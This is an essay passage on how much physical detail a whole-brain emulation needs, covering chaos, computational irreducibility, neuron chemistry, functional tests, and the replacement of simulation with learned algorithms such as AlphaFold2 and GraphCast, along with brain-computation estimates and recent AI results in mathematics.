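### Artificial ears and types of neuron

Robin Hanson is optimistic for a different reason. He argues that organs that process signals depend on very few of their physical properties. An ear is physically complicated, and a detailed simulation of its fluids and tissues would resemble a weather forecast. But when Hanson made the argument, about 200,000 people were already using artificial ears that contain no such simulation. The devices pick out the few features of sound that matter and pass them to the nerve. Hanson expects someone with one real ear and one artificial ear could tell them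 apart, but the artificial one does most of the same jobs.

He argues that brains must be similar, because they keep working after a knock on the head or a moderate dose of a drug that interferes with neurotransmitters. Evolution has shielded their signals from most of what happens around them. He accepts that nobody knows how many properties matter.

The ear is a favourable example because engineers knew what it does and could measure its inputs and outputs, which is not true of most circuits deep in the brain. Cochlear implant users' brains also spend months learning to interpret the new signals, whereas an emulation has no other brain to compensate for its faults. The brain tolerates many chemical disturbances, but a tenth of a milligram of LSD can transform a person's perception for hours by acting on particular receptors. The disturbances the brain can't tolerate show which chemistry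 a model needs to include.

Neurons of one type generally behave alike, so a simulation may not need a separate model for each neuron. Sebastian Seung, in a book excerpt published by Scientific American, notes that this helps more with people than with worms, because the worm's 300 or so neurons belong to about 100 types and nearly every pair needs its own model. He warns that modellers might have to simulate individual atoms if signals outside synapses turn out to be critical. But there are several levels of detail before that one, and levels 6 and 7 track the concentrations of the chemicals that carry such signals with a tiny fraction of the computation.

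Differences between healthy people give an emulation another, often wider, margin of error. The enzyme COMT breaks down dopamine in the front of the brain, and people whose version leaves more dopamine available tend to do better on tests of working memory. An emulation of a particular person would need that person's version, but a generic one could use either, since both are found in normal human brains.

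### Chaos, weather and climate

In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially. If an error doubles in every interval T, then an error that starts at ε₀ becomes

ε(t) = ε₀ · 2^(t/T)

AI Impacts' review *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reports that in connected neurons from a guinea pig's brainstem, errors doubled about every 5 to 10 milliseconds. At 10 milliseconds per doubling, an error of one part in 10^15, roughly the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic, grows as large as the value itself after 50 doublings, or half a second. Making the starting measurement ten times more precise would extend the forecast by only 33 milliseconds. Where a brain is chaotic like this, nobody will be able to predict its exact behavior for long.

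The weather is chaotic too. AI Impacts puts the limit of weather forecasting at about ten days, but notes that some statistical predictions remain possible. We can predict that January in Oslo will be colder than July, but not whether it will rain there on a given day next January. Tiny disturbances affect the exact sequence of events, while the typical pattern depends on lasting conditions such as sunlight and the shape of the land.

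In a brain, the corresponding conditions are its wiring, its synapses and the properties of its cells. An emulation that reproduces these accurately should produce behaviour typical of that brain, which is all premise 3 requires.

An experiment with flashing lights shows what it means to reproduce typical behaviour. Below nine flashes a second, the retina responds to each flash in the same way. Above nine, its response repeats every two flashes, and above 12, every four. Above 15, it becomes chaotic. Even a good model of the retina couldn't predict the individual responses at 20 flashes a second, but it would go through the same changes at the same frequencies.

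Chaotic activity may even help the brain compute probabilities, according to an analysis by two neuroscientists at RIKEN, a Japanese research institute (RIKEN, 2024). If so, an emulation has to be chaotic in the same way, but its activity still doesn't have to follow the same path as the original brain's.

The comparison with climate has limits because, according to AI Impacts, the statistics of a chaotic brain can themselves change, and different starting states can lead to very different kinds of activity. A model therefore has to have the same kinds of activity as a real brain and switch between them about as often. This is hard to do. The Transmitter's *Is the brain uncontrollable like the weather* says it is trivial to make a simulated network have a seizure but very difficult to make a complex one that doesn't.

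Real brains have many mechanisms that keep them stable. In crustaceans, the neural circuits that control the stomach keep working through temperature changes of more than 20 °C, which suggests that a model doesn't need every reaction rate to be exact. But part of that stability comes from slow chemical adjustments inside cells, the kind of detail that modellers like to leave out. A model without these adjustments may be more fragile than a real brain.

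Climate models also show how small-scale detail can affect averages. Most clouds are smaller than the grid squares in these models, so programmers represent them with approximate formulas. Differences between those formulas are a major reason why the models disagree about future warming. Because of chaos, a model doesn't have to include the position of each cloud, but its formulas still have to describe correctly how clouds behave.

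### Systems with no shortcut

The physicist Stephen Wolfram argues that many systems are computationally irreducible, meaning the only way to find out what they will do is to work through every step. His standard example, Rule 30, is a row of black and white cells. At each step, every cell's new colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. The rule fits on one line but produces a pattern that looks random. Wolfram conjectures that there is no fast way to calculate the colour of the central cell after a million steps without running the rule.

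Even if brains are irreducible, a model may be able to leave out some details. An emulation works through every step in time, but at a coarser level of description, and a system that is irreducible at one level may still follow a simple rule at a higher one. The path of each molecule in a gas may be irreducible, yet the pressure follows from the temperature, the volume and the number of molecules. In 2004 Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed that some systems like Rule 30, including ones thought to be irreducible, follow simpler rules when blocks of cells are treated as single units.

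No general theorem says that every system has a simpler rule that leaves out the small-scale details. Sandberg and Bostrom write that predicting the large-scale flow of a turbulent fluid requires simulating the smallest scales as well. They also cite an experiment in which stimulating a single neuron influenced an animal's decision about what it had sensed, so small causes in a brain can have large effects.

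A better reply is that the brain works despite noise. Changing one cell in Rule 30 soon changes a large part of the pattern, so a device that needed the exact pattern would fail if heat kept flipping cells at random. Heat constantly disturbs the atoms in a brain, yet people can still do long division. Whatever the brain computes reliably therefore can't depend on the exact outcome of an irreducible process among its atoms. The neurons may still form an irreducible system. People could still run an emulation of that system, though they couldn't know what it would do without running it.

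### Is a neuron's chemistry part of its job?

Some philosophers think that neuroscientists define a neuron's function too narrowly. In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, Mazviita Chirimuuta draws on work by Rosa Cao and Peter Godfrey-Smith. Cao emphasises that every neuron has many chemical sensors, and that the chain reactions it uses for signalling closely resemble those of its metabolism. Godfrey-Smith calls the line between the brain's information processing and its metabolism "porous". On this view, a model that only turns incoming spikes into outgoing ones leaves out much of what the neuron does. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Rosa Cao, August 7, 2019*, Cao also doubts that any one description of what the brain computes is privileged.

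The noise argument limits how precise chemical signals can be, but it doesn't refute this view. At a concentration of one micromole per litre, a small part of a synapse with a volume of 0.1 cubic micrometres contains about 60 molecules of a chemical. Random movement changes that number by about √60, or 8 molecules, which is 13%. A cell body of 1,000 cubic micrometres contains about 600,000 molecules, and the number varies by only 0.13%. A neuron could therefore use the chemical as a precise signal across the whole cell, but only as a rough one in a single synapse, unless it averages the signal over time.

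In both cases, the model can track concentrations instead of individual molecules without losing information, as long as it adds some random variation where there are few molecules. Cao and Godfrey-Smith's view is therefore a good argument for levels 6 to 9 but a poor one for level 10.

Chirimuuta goes further. She calls a system practically medium independent if it meets two conditions:

- some formal description of it could feasibly run on a fundamentally different material;
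- that description accounts for everything the system is known to do.

She argues that brains fail this test because of how they evolved. Neurons take a lot of energy and material to build and run, so natural selection favoured brains that get as much signalling as possible from these resources. If a brain's fine physical details made no difference to its function, the brain would be wasting resources it could have used for signalling. A description simple enough to run on a computer would therefore miss much of what the brain does, and a complete one would need too much computing power. Chirimuuta concludes that human-like AI on digital hardware isn't feasible, though her definition of "human-like" includes consciousness.

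She illustrates the point with a person who signals by moving one arm. The arm carries one bit if it can only be up or down, and far more if every angle means something different. But the number of useful angles depends on how well the viewer can tell them apart. If the arm moves through 180° and the viewer can distinguish steps of 10°, there are 19 positions, or 4.2 bits. Steps of 1° would give 7.5 bits. Because of noise, even a signal that makes full use of its medium carries a finite amount of information.

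Chirimuuta accepts that the need to manage noise limits how much of its medium a brain can use, so her argument is compatible with the noise floor. It suggests that brains use their physical details most of the way down to that floor, which would put the level of detail a simulation needs towards the lower end of the table.

It is uncertain how far down the details that matter go, because evolution also favours reliability. A brain has to keep working through fevers, injuries and ageing, and one that depended on every detail of its chemistry would break easily. Chirimuuta doesn't claim that brains are perfectly efficient, and she cites a 2018 model of part of the visual cortex, by Anton Arkhipov and colleagues, in which an extremely simplified version performed surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one.

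Her step from "inefficient" to "infeasible" also needs numbers, which she suggests researchers should estimate. Simulating astrocytes, neuromodulators and the other extra signals takes about 6 × 10^15 FLOP/s if a model can treat them coarsely. That is well within the speed of an exascale computer, so her conclusion would be wrong. If the model has to track 100 chemicals in each of 10^16 compartments, as at level 6, it needs 10^25 FLOP/s, which is beyond today's computers, and her conclusion would be right for now.

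### Enough for one purpose

A level of detail can be enough for one purpose and not for another. Fulcher (2026) studied why models that treat the cortex as a plain curved sheet reproduce many large-scale patterns in brain activity, even though they leave out the long fibres that directly connect distant areas. In these models, activity spreads across the surface in waves, and only the shape of the surface matters.

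Fulcher simulated a sheet of this kind with and without long-range fibres. The fibres made little difference to slow, spontaneous activity over several seconds, but a large difference to the response in the first tens of milliseconds after a stimulus. So geometry alone may be enough to explain a brain scan of someone lying at rest, but not how that person recognises a face. These results come from a mathematical model and don't show how well either version matches a particular brain.

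The finding suggests that tests using slow data can miss errors in a simulation. Wenlian Lu's team compared its simulation of 86 billion neurons with functional MRI recordings, which measure changes over seconds. The simulation could have matched the recordings well even if much of its long-range wiring was wrong.

### Testing whether a model has enough detail

In principle, researchers can find out which details matter by building the most detailed model they can, removing one kind of detail at a time, and seeing when the behaviour changes by more than the noise floor. Sandberg and Bostrom propose using such a model as a "gold standard". The detailed model may itself be wrong, so researchers also have to compare it with living brains.

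One way to test a brain model is to have it predict brain activity. Jan-Matthis Lueckmann and colleagues released the Zebrafish Activity Prediction Benchmark (ZAPBench) in 2025, using recordings of more than 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish. A program is given a stretch of activity and must predict roughly the next half-minute. The benchmark provides shared data and a shared scoring method, which brain modelling has mostly lacked.

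A high score on ZAPBench wouldn't prove that a model is an emulation. The first programs tested on it were general forecasting networks that didn't contain the fish's wiring. The recordings capture about one image a second, which is too slow to show individual spikes. Chaos and noise also limit how high a model can score, so a fair test would compare its errors with the differences between repeated trials in the same fish. Zanichelli and colleagues want tests to cover behaviour in a body and responses to deliberate disturbances, as well as predictions of activity. For example, if researchers silenced the same group of cells in the fish and the model, a program that had only learned the usual patterns would probably fail to match the fish.

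*Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) proposes two sets of tests for human emulations. The first compares network activity, such as how often neurons fire, how regular the gaps between spikes are and how closely cells fire together. These tests can expose faults in the program as well as missing biology. For example, time steps that are too long make neurons fire together artificially, and the effect fades as the steps get shorter.

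The second set consists of psychological tests like those people already take. They include remembering a sequence of letters, naming the ink colour of the word "red" printed in green, planning a series of moves and recalling personal memories. The emulation should match the original person's score, not beat it, so an emulation of a dyslexic person should also be dyslexic.

Linssen and Koene, who work for the Carboncopies Foundation, a group devoted to mind uploading, assume that emulation will succeed but are cautious about the tests for it. No standard set of tests exists, nobody has agreed on passing scores, and they consider even a comprehensive set necessary but not sufficient. They also expect no sharp boundary between enough detail and too little. When modellers merge the compartments of a neuron, for instance, the errors grow gradually, and there is no established rule for where to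 stop.

Which details can be left out also depends on how long the test lasts. Sandberg and Bostrom think that an emulation could probably omit the growth of new neurons if it only had to work for a few days. Some synapses in an adult brain appear or disappear within hours to days, and dendrites grow and retract over months. A model without these changes might pass every test in its first few hours but be unable to learn a language.

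## Replacing simulation with higher-level algorithms

A program could work out what a pocket calculator shows for 27 + 35 by calculating the voltage in each of its transistors, but it would be far easier to add the numbers. Addition is an algorithmic primitive, a basic operation defined by what it computes rather than by its physical parts. Anything that follows the rules of addition can replace the calculator's adding circuit, whether it uses transistors, gears or beads on wires.

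Carlsmith gives two examples of how much computation this can save. The first is the 6502, a 1970s processor that ran at about a million cycles a second. One program that simulated its transistors managed about a thousand cycles a second on a computer that ran at about a billion, so each simulated cycle took about a million cycles of the newer machine. The second is the V100, a GPU with about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock speed of about 10^9 ticks a second. Someone who didn't know how it worked might assume one operation per transistor per tick, or 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Its real capacity is about 10^14 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times less. Estimates that count neurons and synapses could be too high for the same reason.

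Replacing a circuit with a primitive loses information. A program that just adds two numbers can't show how fast a calculator drains its battery or what it would display if a transistor failed. The primitive also has to reproduce the circuit's actual output. Many cheap calculators give 0.9999999 for 1 ÷ 3 × 3 because they keep only about eight digits. A program that has to match them must apply their rounding rule, but it can do so without simulating their transistors.

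### Protein folding and weather forecasts

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. In 2011 D. E. Shaw Research used the first Anton supercomputer to simulate the folding of 12 small, fast-folding proteins, atom by atom. The runs covered between 100 microseconds and a millisecond of simulated time, and most of the proteins reached shapes close to those measured in laboratories. Even an Anton 3 takes about ten days to simulate a millisecond, and many larger proteins need seconds or longer to fold.

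AlphaFold2, which DeepMind introduced in 2020, predicts a protein's final shape without simulating how it folds. It takes about a minute on one GPU for a protein of 384 amino acids. In a blind test that year, its typical error in the position of a protein's backbone was about a tenth of a nanometre, roughly the width of an atom.

DeepMind trained AlphaFold2 on about 170,000 protein structures that scientists had measured over five decades. Measuring them again would cost about $17 billion, at a common estimate of $100,000 each. The program also compares a protein with its relatives in other species, because amino acids that mutate together are often in contact. It is less reliable for proteins with few known relatives. It doesn't show how a protein folds, how long that takes or how the finished protein moves, so researchers still have to simulate or measure these things.

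Weather forecasting shows a similar reduction in computation. The usual method divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture, in steps of a few minutes. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, is a neural network that uses the weather now and six hours ago to predict the weather six hours ahead. Running it 40 times in a row gives a ten-day forecast. This takes less than a minute on one chip, compared with about an hour on a supercomputer for the leading physical model, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' own. GraphCast was more accurate than that model on 90% of 1,380 measures.

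GraphCast was trained on 39 years of global weather records that themselves depend on a physical model, because forecasters fill gaps in the observations by adjusting a physical simulation until it fits the measurements. GraphCast also needs a starting state produced this way. Its training penalised the average error, so when a storm's future position is uncertain, it predicts a blurred, weaker storm. In 2025 Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues found that the European physical model was still better than GraphCast and similar networks at forecasting record-breaking heat, cold and wind. Such events lie outside the range of the training data, but the equations of physics still apply to them.

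### Candidates in the brain

No one has a full account of which operations the brain's circuits perform. Dean (2017), in *Inferring Mesoscale Models of Neural Computation*, called for a theory at a level between single cells and behaviour, comparable to the digital description of a computer. Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014), in *The atoms of neural computation*, had questioned the idea that the cortex repeats a single circuit. In a companion document, *Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation*, they proposed that it contains many different building blocks. The table lists some of their candidates, which a theory of the kind Dean called for might include.

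| Operation | Possible method | Possible location |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising things quickly | Layers of feature detectors | Visual system |
| Working memory | Activity that sustains itself | Prefrontal cortex |
| Making decisions | Competition in which the strongest signal suppresses the rest | Prefrontal cortex |
| Controlling sensitivity | Dividing each signal by the total | Many cortical areas |
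| Putting events in order | Chains of neurons that fire in turn | Language and motor areas |
| Binding a value to a variable | Pointers, or multiplied patterns | Prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia |

Controlling sensitivity is the easiest to write down. In its simplest form, the response r of neuron i to an input d_i is

r_i = d_i / (σ + Σ_j d_j)

where σ is a constant and the sum covers all the neurons in the group. With σ = 1, inputs of 10 and 30 produce responses of 0.24 and 0.73. If the light becomes ten times brighter, inputs of 100 and 300 produce 0.25 and 0.75. The pattern stays almost the same, so the neurons can represent it in shade or sunlight. A program can do this with a few additions and one division per neuron, without simulating any ion channels.

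Binding is harder to identify. To understand "the dog chased the cat", a brain has to record that the dog is the subject. In one theory, activity in one part of the prefrontal cortex acts as a pointer to another part, where the value, "dog", is stored. In a second, cells for "subject" and "dog" fire in synchrony. A third multiplies patterns of activity. If "subject" is (1, −1, −1, 1) and "dog" is (1, 1, −1, −1), multiplying them position by position gives (1, −1, 1, −1), and multiplying that by "subject" gives back "dog". The same connections would work for "cat". Marcus and colleagues wrote that experiments were still needed to tell such theories apart, and they called their whole list a preliminary guess.

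Finding primitives by studying the hardware is difficult even in a machine that people designed. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated 6502 microprocessor running three video games. When they disabled transistors one at a time, they found some that only one game needed. Those transistors belonged to general-purpose circuits, but a neuroscientist might conclude that the ones needed only for *Donkey Kong* were specialised for that game. None of the methods revealed how the chip processes information.

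Some evidence suggests that a group of neurons can be described more simply than by tracking each cell. Carlsmith cites a 2017 analysis in which Emil Wärnberg and Arvind Kumar report that about ten variables capture most of the activity in local networks of thousands of neurons. If only those variables mattered to the brain's function, a model could track them and ignore the individual cells. But experimenters usually record animals doing simple tasks, and describing neural activity during more varied behavior might take many more variables.

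### One repeated circuit or many

Marcus and colleagues doubted the decades-old idea that the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, consists of one small "canonical" circuit repeated many times. Each copy would perform the same computation on different inputs, so a programmer would need to discover only one algorithm.

Marcus and colleagues objected that after nearly forty years neuroscientists still didn't agree on what the circuit was or did. They also listed differences between cortical areas. Pyramidal cells in the prefrontal cortex have up to 23 times as many dendritic spines, the small bumps where most excitatory synapses form, as those in the primary visual areas. The main local connections in the motor cortex run from layer 2 down to layer 5, while sensory areas have prominent upward connections. The areas might use different algorithms, or the same algorithm with different settings.

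In 2014 they argued against a uniform cortex partly because deep learning, which repeats similar layers of artificial neurons, had made little progress in reasoning and understanding language. Networks of this kind now do both well. This removes one reason for thinking that a uniform system couldn't do what the cortex does, though it doesn't show that the cortex is uniform.

Programmers may not have to identify the primitives first. Marblestone, Wayne and Kording pointed out in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (2016) that machine learning mostly starts with a simple, fairly uniform network and adjusts it to reduce a measure of error. Any specialised operations then develop through training.

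Training sometimes produces operations like the brain's. Carlsmith describes image-recognition networks whose early layers detect edges at particular angles, as neurons in the primary visual cortex do. In 2019 Santiago Cadena and colleagues used such a network to predict how neurons in a monkey's visual cortex would respond to pictures. It explained 51.6% of the explainable variation in the responses, slightly more than the 49.8% for a network trained directly on the recordings. The similarity isn't entirely independent evidence, since Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* traces the layered design of such networks to studies of the visual cortex in cats.

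### How much information the genome contains

The physicist Michael Nielsen made a more general argument that the brain has a compact description. In *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his online book *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, he compared the genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees with the brain's wiring:

1. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at roughly 125 million of their 3 billion base pairs.
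2. Each base pair is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits to record. The difference is therefore 250 million bits.
3. Suppose that half of it concerns the brain. That leaves 125 million bits, the equivalent of about 25 million words of English, or 30 King James Bibles.
4. A human brain has about 10^14 connections. Recording ten numbers for each takes about 7 × 10^16 bits.
5. The wiring therefore contains over 500 million times as much information as the genetic difference.

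The genome can't list every neural connection, so it must specify general principles for building a brain. Nielsen concluded that people working together could one day understand those principles.

The weakest step is the comparison with chimpanzees. Chimpanzees can solve problems, use tools and learn from one another, and they share most of the genes behind these abilities with us. Nielsen acknowledged this, but guessed that the most interesting principles lie in the genetic difference. The argument doesn't depend on that guess, because the whole human genome contains only about 6 × 10^9 bits, less than a ten-millionth of his figure for the wiring. Even at one byte per connection, the wiring takes 8 × 10^14 bits, over 100,000 times as much as the genome.

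A bigger problem is that most of the information in an adult brain may come from experience. Carlsmith cites an estimate that a retina sends the brain about 20 million bits a second. Someone awake 16 hours a day would receive about 8 × 10^15 bits from each eye by age 20. Much of this is repetitive, and the brain keeps only a little of it, but the total is more than 60 million times Nielsen's 125 million bits. The genome argument therefore supports the idea that a system able to learn can be described compactly, but it is much weaker evidence about the system's size after it has learned.

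The genome also works only inside a cell. Unless a program simulated the cell too, it would need a direct description of the brain's learning rules, which might be longer than the genes. Even a short description may be hard to find. There are 2^125,000,000 strings of 125 million bits, and evolution took hundreds of millions of years to arrive at ours.

Nielsen doubted that anyone would find a really short program for AI, by which he meant one of up to a thousand lines of code. He still thought researchers should work as if one existed, because optimists try more things. Later systems came closer to this in code length than he expected. Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT, a program that trains a small language model, has only about 600 lines, not counting the software libraries it uses. But the trained model needs over 100 million learned numbers to write a sentence.

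### Ferrets that saw with their auditory cortex

If different parts of the cortex learn in the same way, a part that normally handles sound should be able to learn to handle sight. In 2000 Mriganka Sur's group reported testing this by rerouting signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the auditory cortex. In a normal visual cortex, columns of neurons each respond best to edges at one angle, and neighbouring columns form an orderly map of angles. A similar but messier map developed in the ferrets' auditory cortex. The animals also learned to respond to flashes of light using the rewired area.

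Nielsen called the result astonishing but only limited evidence for a common principle, because the tests measured very crude aspects of vision. Marcus and colleagues had further objections. The visual and auditory areas might recognise patterns by a shared method that other areas don't use. The rewired cortex also kept some of its original properties. Finally, the experiment relied on chemical signals that guide growing nerve fibres and are common to both senses, and in 2014 Marcus and colleagues knew of no successful attempt to send visual signals to a very different area, such as the prefrontal cortex. The experiment is good evidence that experience helps to shape sensory cortex, but it can't show that one algorithm is enough for planning or language.

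Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, thought that no single principle could explain intelligence. His book *The Society of Mind* describes a mind as a large collection of simple but very different processes. He later pointed out that the brain has hundreds of regions with different structures, many of them involved in different mental activities.

Nielsen replied that one principle can produce many different structures, as gravity produces the paths of both planets and comets. That is possible, but gravity was a convincing explanation because Newton's theory predicted the paths, and nobody has a theory that predicts the brain's regions. Even if Minsky is right, algorithms could still replace simulation, but programmers or a training process would have to find many algorithms instead of one.

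### Are brain cells easier to replace than brains?

Robin Hanson's comparison of brain emulation with ordinary AI depends on how complicated the algorithms that replace the simulation have to be. On Overcoming Bias, he grants that a brain can't be simpler than its cells. But the simplest program that does what a brain does could be simpler than the simplest program that does what a cell does. That would require a simple way of being intelligent to exist, and evolution to have found one that relies on very complex cells instead. He thinks this is unlikely, because evolution also searched for brains that were simpler and needed fewer resources.

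Hanson added that people do a huge range of tasks. Even if each task needed only a simple program, the complete set could still need a very complicated one. What cells do in the first stages of sight and hearing seems fairly simple, so he bet that brain cells would be easier to model than whole brains.

He may be right about complexity but wrong about which route is easier. He assumed that both routes require people to understand something well enough to build a replacement. Training weakens that requirement, because a language model can work without anyone understanding the billions of numbers in it. A replacement for many of a brain's abilities can therefore be extremely complicated and still practical.

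Training can help emulation too, as it did with the cell properties in the fly's visual system. But recordings of what individual human brain cells do are far scarcer than records of what human brains produce, which include the trillions of words and huge numbers of pictures and videos that people have put on the internet.

### Estimates based on tasks

Engineers can also estimate how much computation a brain does by finding a part whose job a program already performs, measuring the program and scaling up. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, started with the retina. It sends signals along about a million fibres, each of which reports edges or motion in one patch of the image, about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a motion, so the retina's work took

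10^6 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain. He put the number of neurons at 100 billion, which leaves 1,000 instructions per second for each. He accepted that this was probably too few to simulate a neuron, but he had in mind efficient programs that do the job of a thousand neurons together.

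Carlsmith found that scaling up from the retina gives estimates for the whole brain ranging from 10^12 to 10^20 FLOP/s. The high figures come from neural networks that predict the retina's exact spikes, which Moravec's programs didn't attempt. The estimates also depend on whether the scaling uses mass, volume, energy, neurons or synapses. Researchers have found that the retina does much more than detect edges and motion. For example, it anticipates where a moving object will be and signals when an expected flash doesn't come.

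Carlsmith based his estimate for the visual cortex on an image classifier that labels pictures about as well as people do on a standard test. The classifier needs about 10^9 operations per picture, or 10^10 FLOP/s at ten pictures a second. For his middle estimate, he multiplied this by 100, because people recognise more kinds of object in more difficult conditions, and assumed that the task takes up 1% of the visual cortex, or between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain. That gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain, and other assumptions widen the range to between 10^13 and 3 × 10^17.

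Carlsmith gives these figures less weight than his estimate from the brain's mechanisms, partly because nobody knows what share of the visual cortex such a program replaces. He compares the question to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. How much neural activity a task takes can also be a poor guide to how hard the task is for a computer. Multiplying two long numbers in one's head takes a huge number of spikes, but a computer does it in one operation.

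Still, most of these figures are far below the computation needed to simulate a brain in chemical detail. Today's language models also need far less. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each word fragment needs about 2 × 10^11 operations per fragment, since it uses each parameter for one multiplication and one addition. At 50 fragments a second, that is 10^13 FLOP/s. Much of the computation happens earlier, during training. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that needs 10^10 operations to label a picture but took about 10^19 to train.

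### Models that predict brain activity

Some researchers train networks on brain recordings instead of text or pictures. In 2025, Andreas Tolias of Stanford University and colleagues published a "digital twin" of the mouse visual cortex, trained on the activity of neurons in mice watching action films. According to the podcast episode *Building AI simulations of the human brain*, the twin can predict how the neurons would respond to new images. In *Foundation models and digital twins of the brain*, Tolias describes such twins as predictive models that link what an animal sees, what its neurons do and how it behaves. Researchers can try thousands of images on the model, then check the most interesting results in a living mouse.

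Stanford has begun a human version. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the project plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, or around 140 hours each. It also reports that questions remain about whether the project is useful and feasible.

According to the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026), the team will use two kinds of scanner. A powerful MRI machine locates brain activity to within about a millimetre, and magnetic sensors worn on the head track it millisecond by millisecond. In the first experiments, volunteers will watch and listen to natural scenes, remember them and describe them. The researchers will then test the model on new situations and compare it with simpler models.

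These models don't emulate a brain, because a network can predict activity correctly through completely different internal steps. The Stanford model also won't contain a map of anyone's synapses, and each of its MRI measurements will mix the activity of thousands of cells.

The Stanford team proposes that a model required to match both kinds of recording, as well as people's behaviour, will reveal brain activity in finer detail than either scanner can measure. This might work for patterns that groups of cells share, but it is unlikely to recover the details of individual cells. Networks with very different parts can produce the same activity, as the stomach circuit of lobsters and crabs shows.

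A predictive model could still be intelligent. If it learned to predict what people say and do in enough new situations, it would have to solve many of the problems they solve. It would then be another higher-level algorithm, trained on brain scans as well as words.

### What AI has done without simulating a brain

Artificial neurons add up weighted inputs and apply a simple rule to the total. They have no ion channels, neurotransmitters or glia, and most don't produce spikes. According to Quanta Magazine, the standard training method, backpropagation, wasn't directly based on neuroscience either. In the same article, the neuroscientist Thomas Naselaris describes the field as "discovering new routes to intelligence" rather than re-creating human biology.

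By late 2026 such systems were solving problems that had defeated the best human mathematicians. De Toffoli and Duede report in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that in May AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős, and that on 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This statement about prime numbers dates from 1859, and many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their field. A computer has checked the proof.

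De Toffoli and Duede argue that a real proof has to give people understanding, which these proofs don't. That is a reasonable view of what mathematics is for, but it doesn't make the problems any easier, and a human who had found the same proofs would have seemed extraordinarily intelligent.

Professionals are still ahead of AI in deciding what to work on. In VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), Carl Franzen writes that human researchers still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and make sense of the results. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström describes a colleague who concluded that AI can't be creative because it has never posed a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström regards this as moving the goalposts. Very few mathematicians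 have posed such a question either, so the test would also exclude nearly all of them.

These results change what the "simulate everything" argument is useful for. It was originally meant to convince people that machine intelligence was possible when no machine showed much of it. Machines that prove famous conjectures are more direct evidence, and don't depend on claims about simulating physics. They also provide a tractable method, which the argument never did. The argument still matters for what machines can't yet do, such as choosing good problems. If people can do this and a brain can be simulated, then some program can do it too.

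AI has succeeded without copying brains, but it has used what brains produce. Language models learn from human writing, much as the model trained on a diary learns from the diary's author. Further training on problems with checkable answers lets them go beyond their examples, and nobody had written a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for them to imitate.

### Does a theory of creativity have to come first?

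David Deutsch agrees that machine intelligence must be possible, but he has long argued that programmers can't reach it with their current methods. In his 2012 essay he wrote that it would take a breakthrough in philosophy, a theory of how brains create explanations. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he described thinking as guessing explanations and criticising them. A chess program improves by narrowing its search to moves that lead to a fixed goal, whereas a person can decide to lose, or invent a different game. A thinker's goals are among the ideas it creates and revises. He therefore concluded that training a program to meet a testable objective "will have to be dropped".

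Deutsch's own essay contains a counterexample to the strongest form of this claim. Evolution produced human thought without a philosophical theory, so a process that varies designs and keeps the successful ones can produce a creative thinker. Deutsch considers repeating that process in a virtual world and objects that it would cause vast suffering, but this moral objection doesn't show that the process would fail.

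The mathematical results of 2026 are also evidence against Deutsch's view, though less decisive. Developers trained the systems largely on testable objectives, such as predicting the next word or reaching a correct answer, and the systems found proofs that nobody had thought of. Deutsch could reply that he always accepted that the technique was useful for particular tasks, and that people chose the problems.

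At an event on 24 September 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked David Deutsch to suppose that a future model, GPT-8, solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had chosen that problem and how it had solved it (SlashGear, *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*). Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. He maintained that human thinking is mainly about choosing motivations, not about turning them into actions.

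Fourteen months later, VentureBeat included "a candidate framework for quantizing gravity" among the results that AI had helped to produce in ten days of November 2026. This doesn't yet meet the condition Deutsch accepted, because physicists would have to establish that the framework is right, and the AI would have to have picked the problem for reasons of its own. But the condition doesn't require a theory of creativity, so if a trained system met it, Deutsch would have to accept that the system had become creative without anyone having such a theory.
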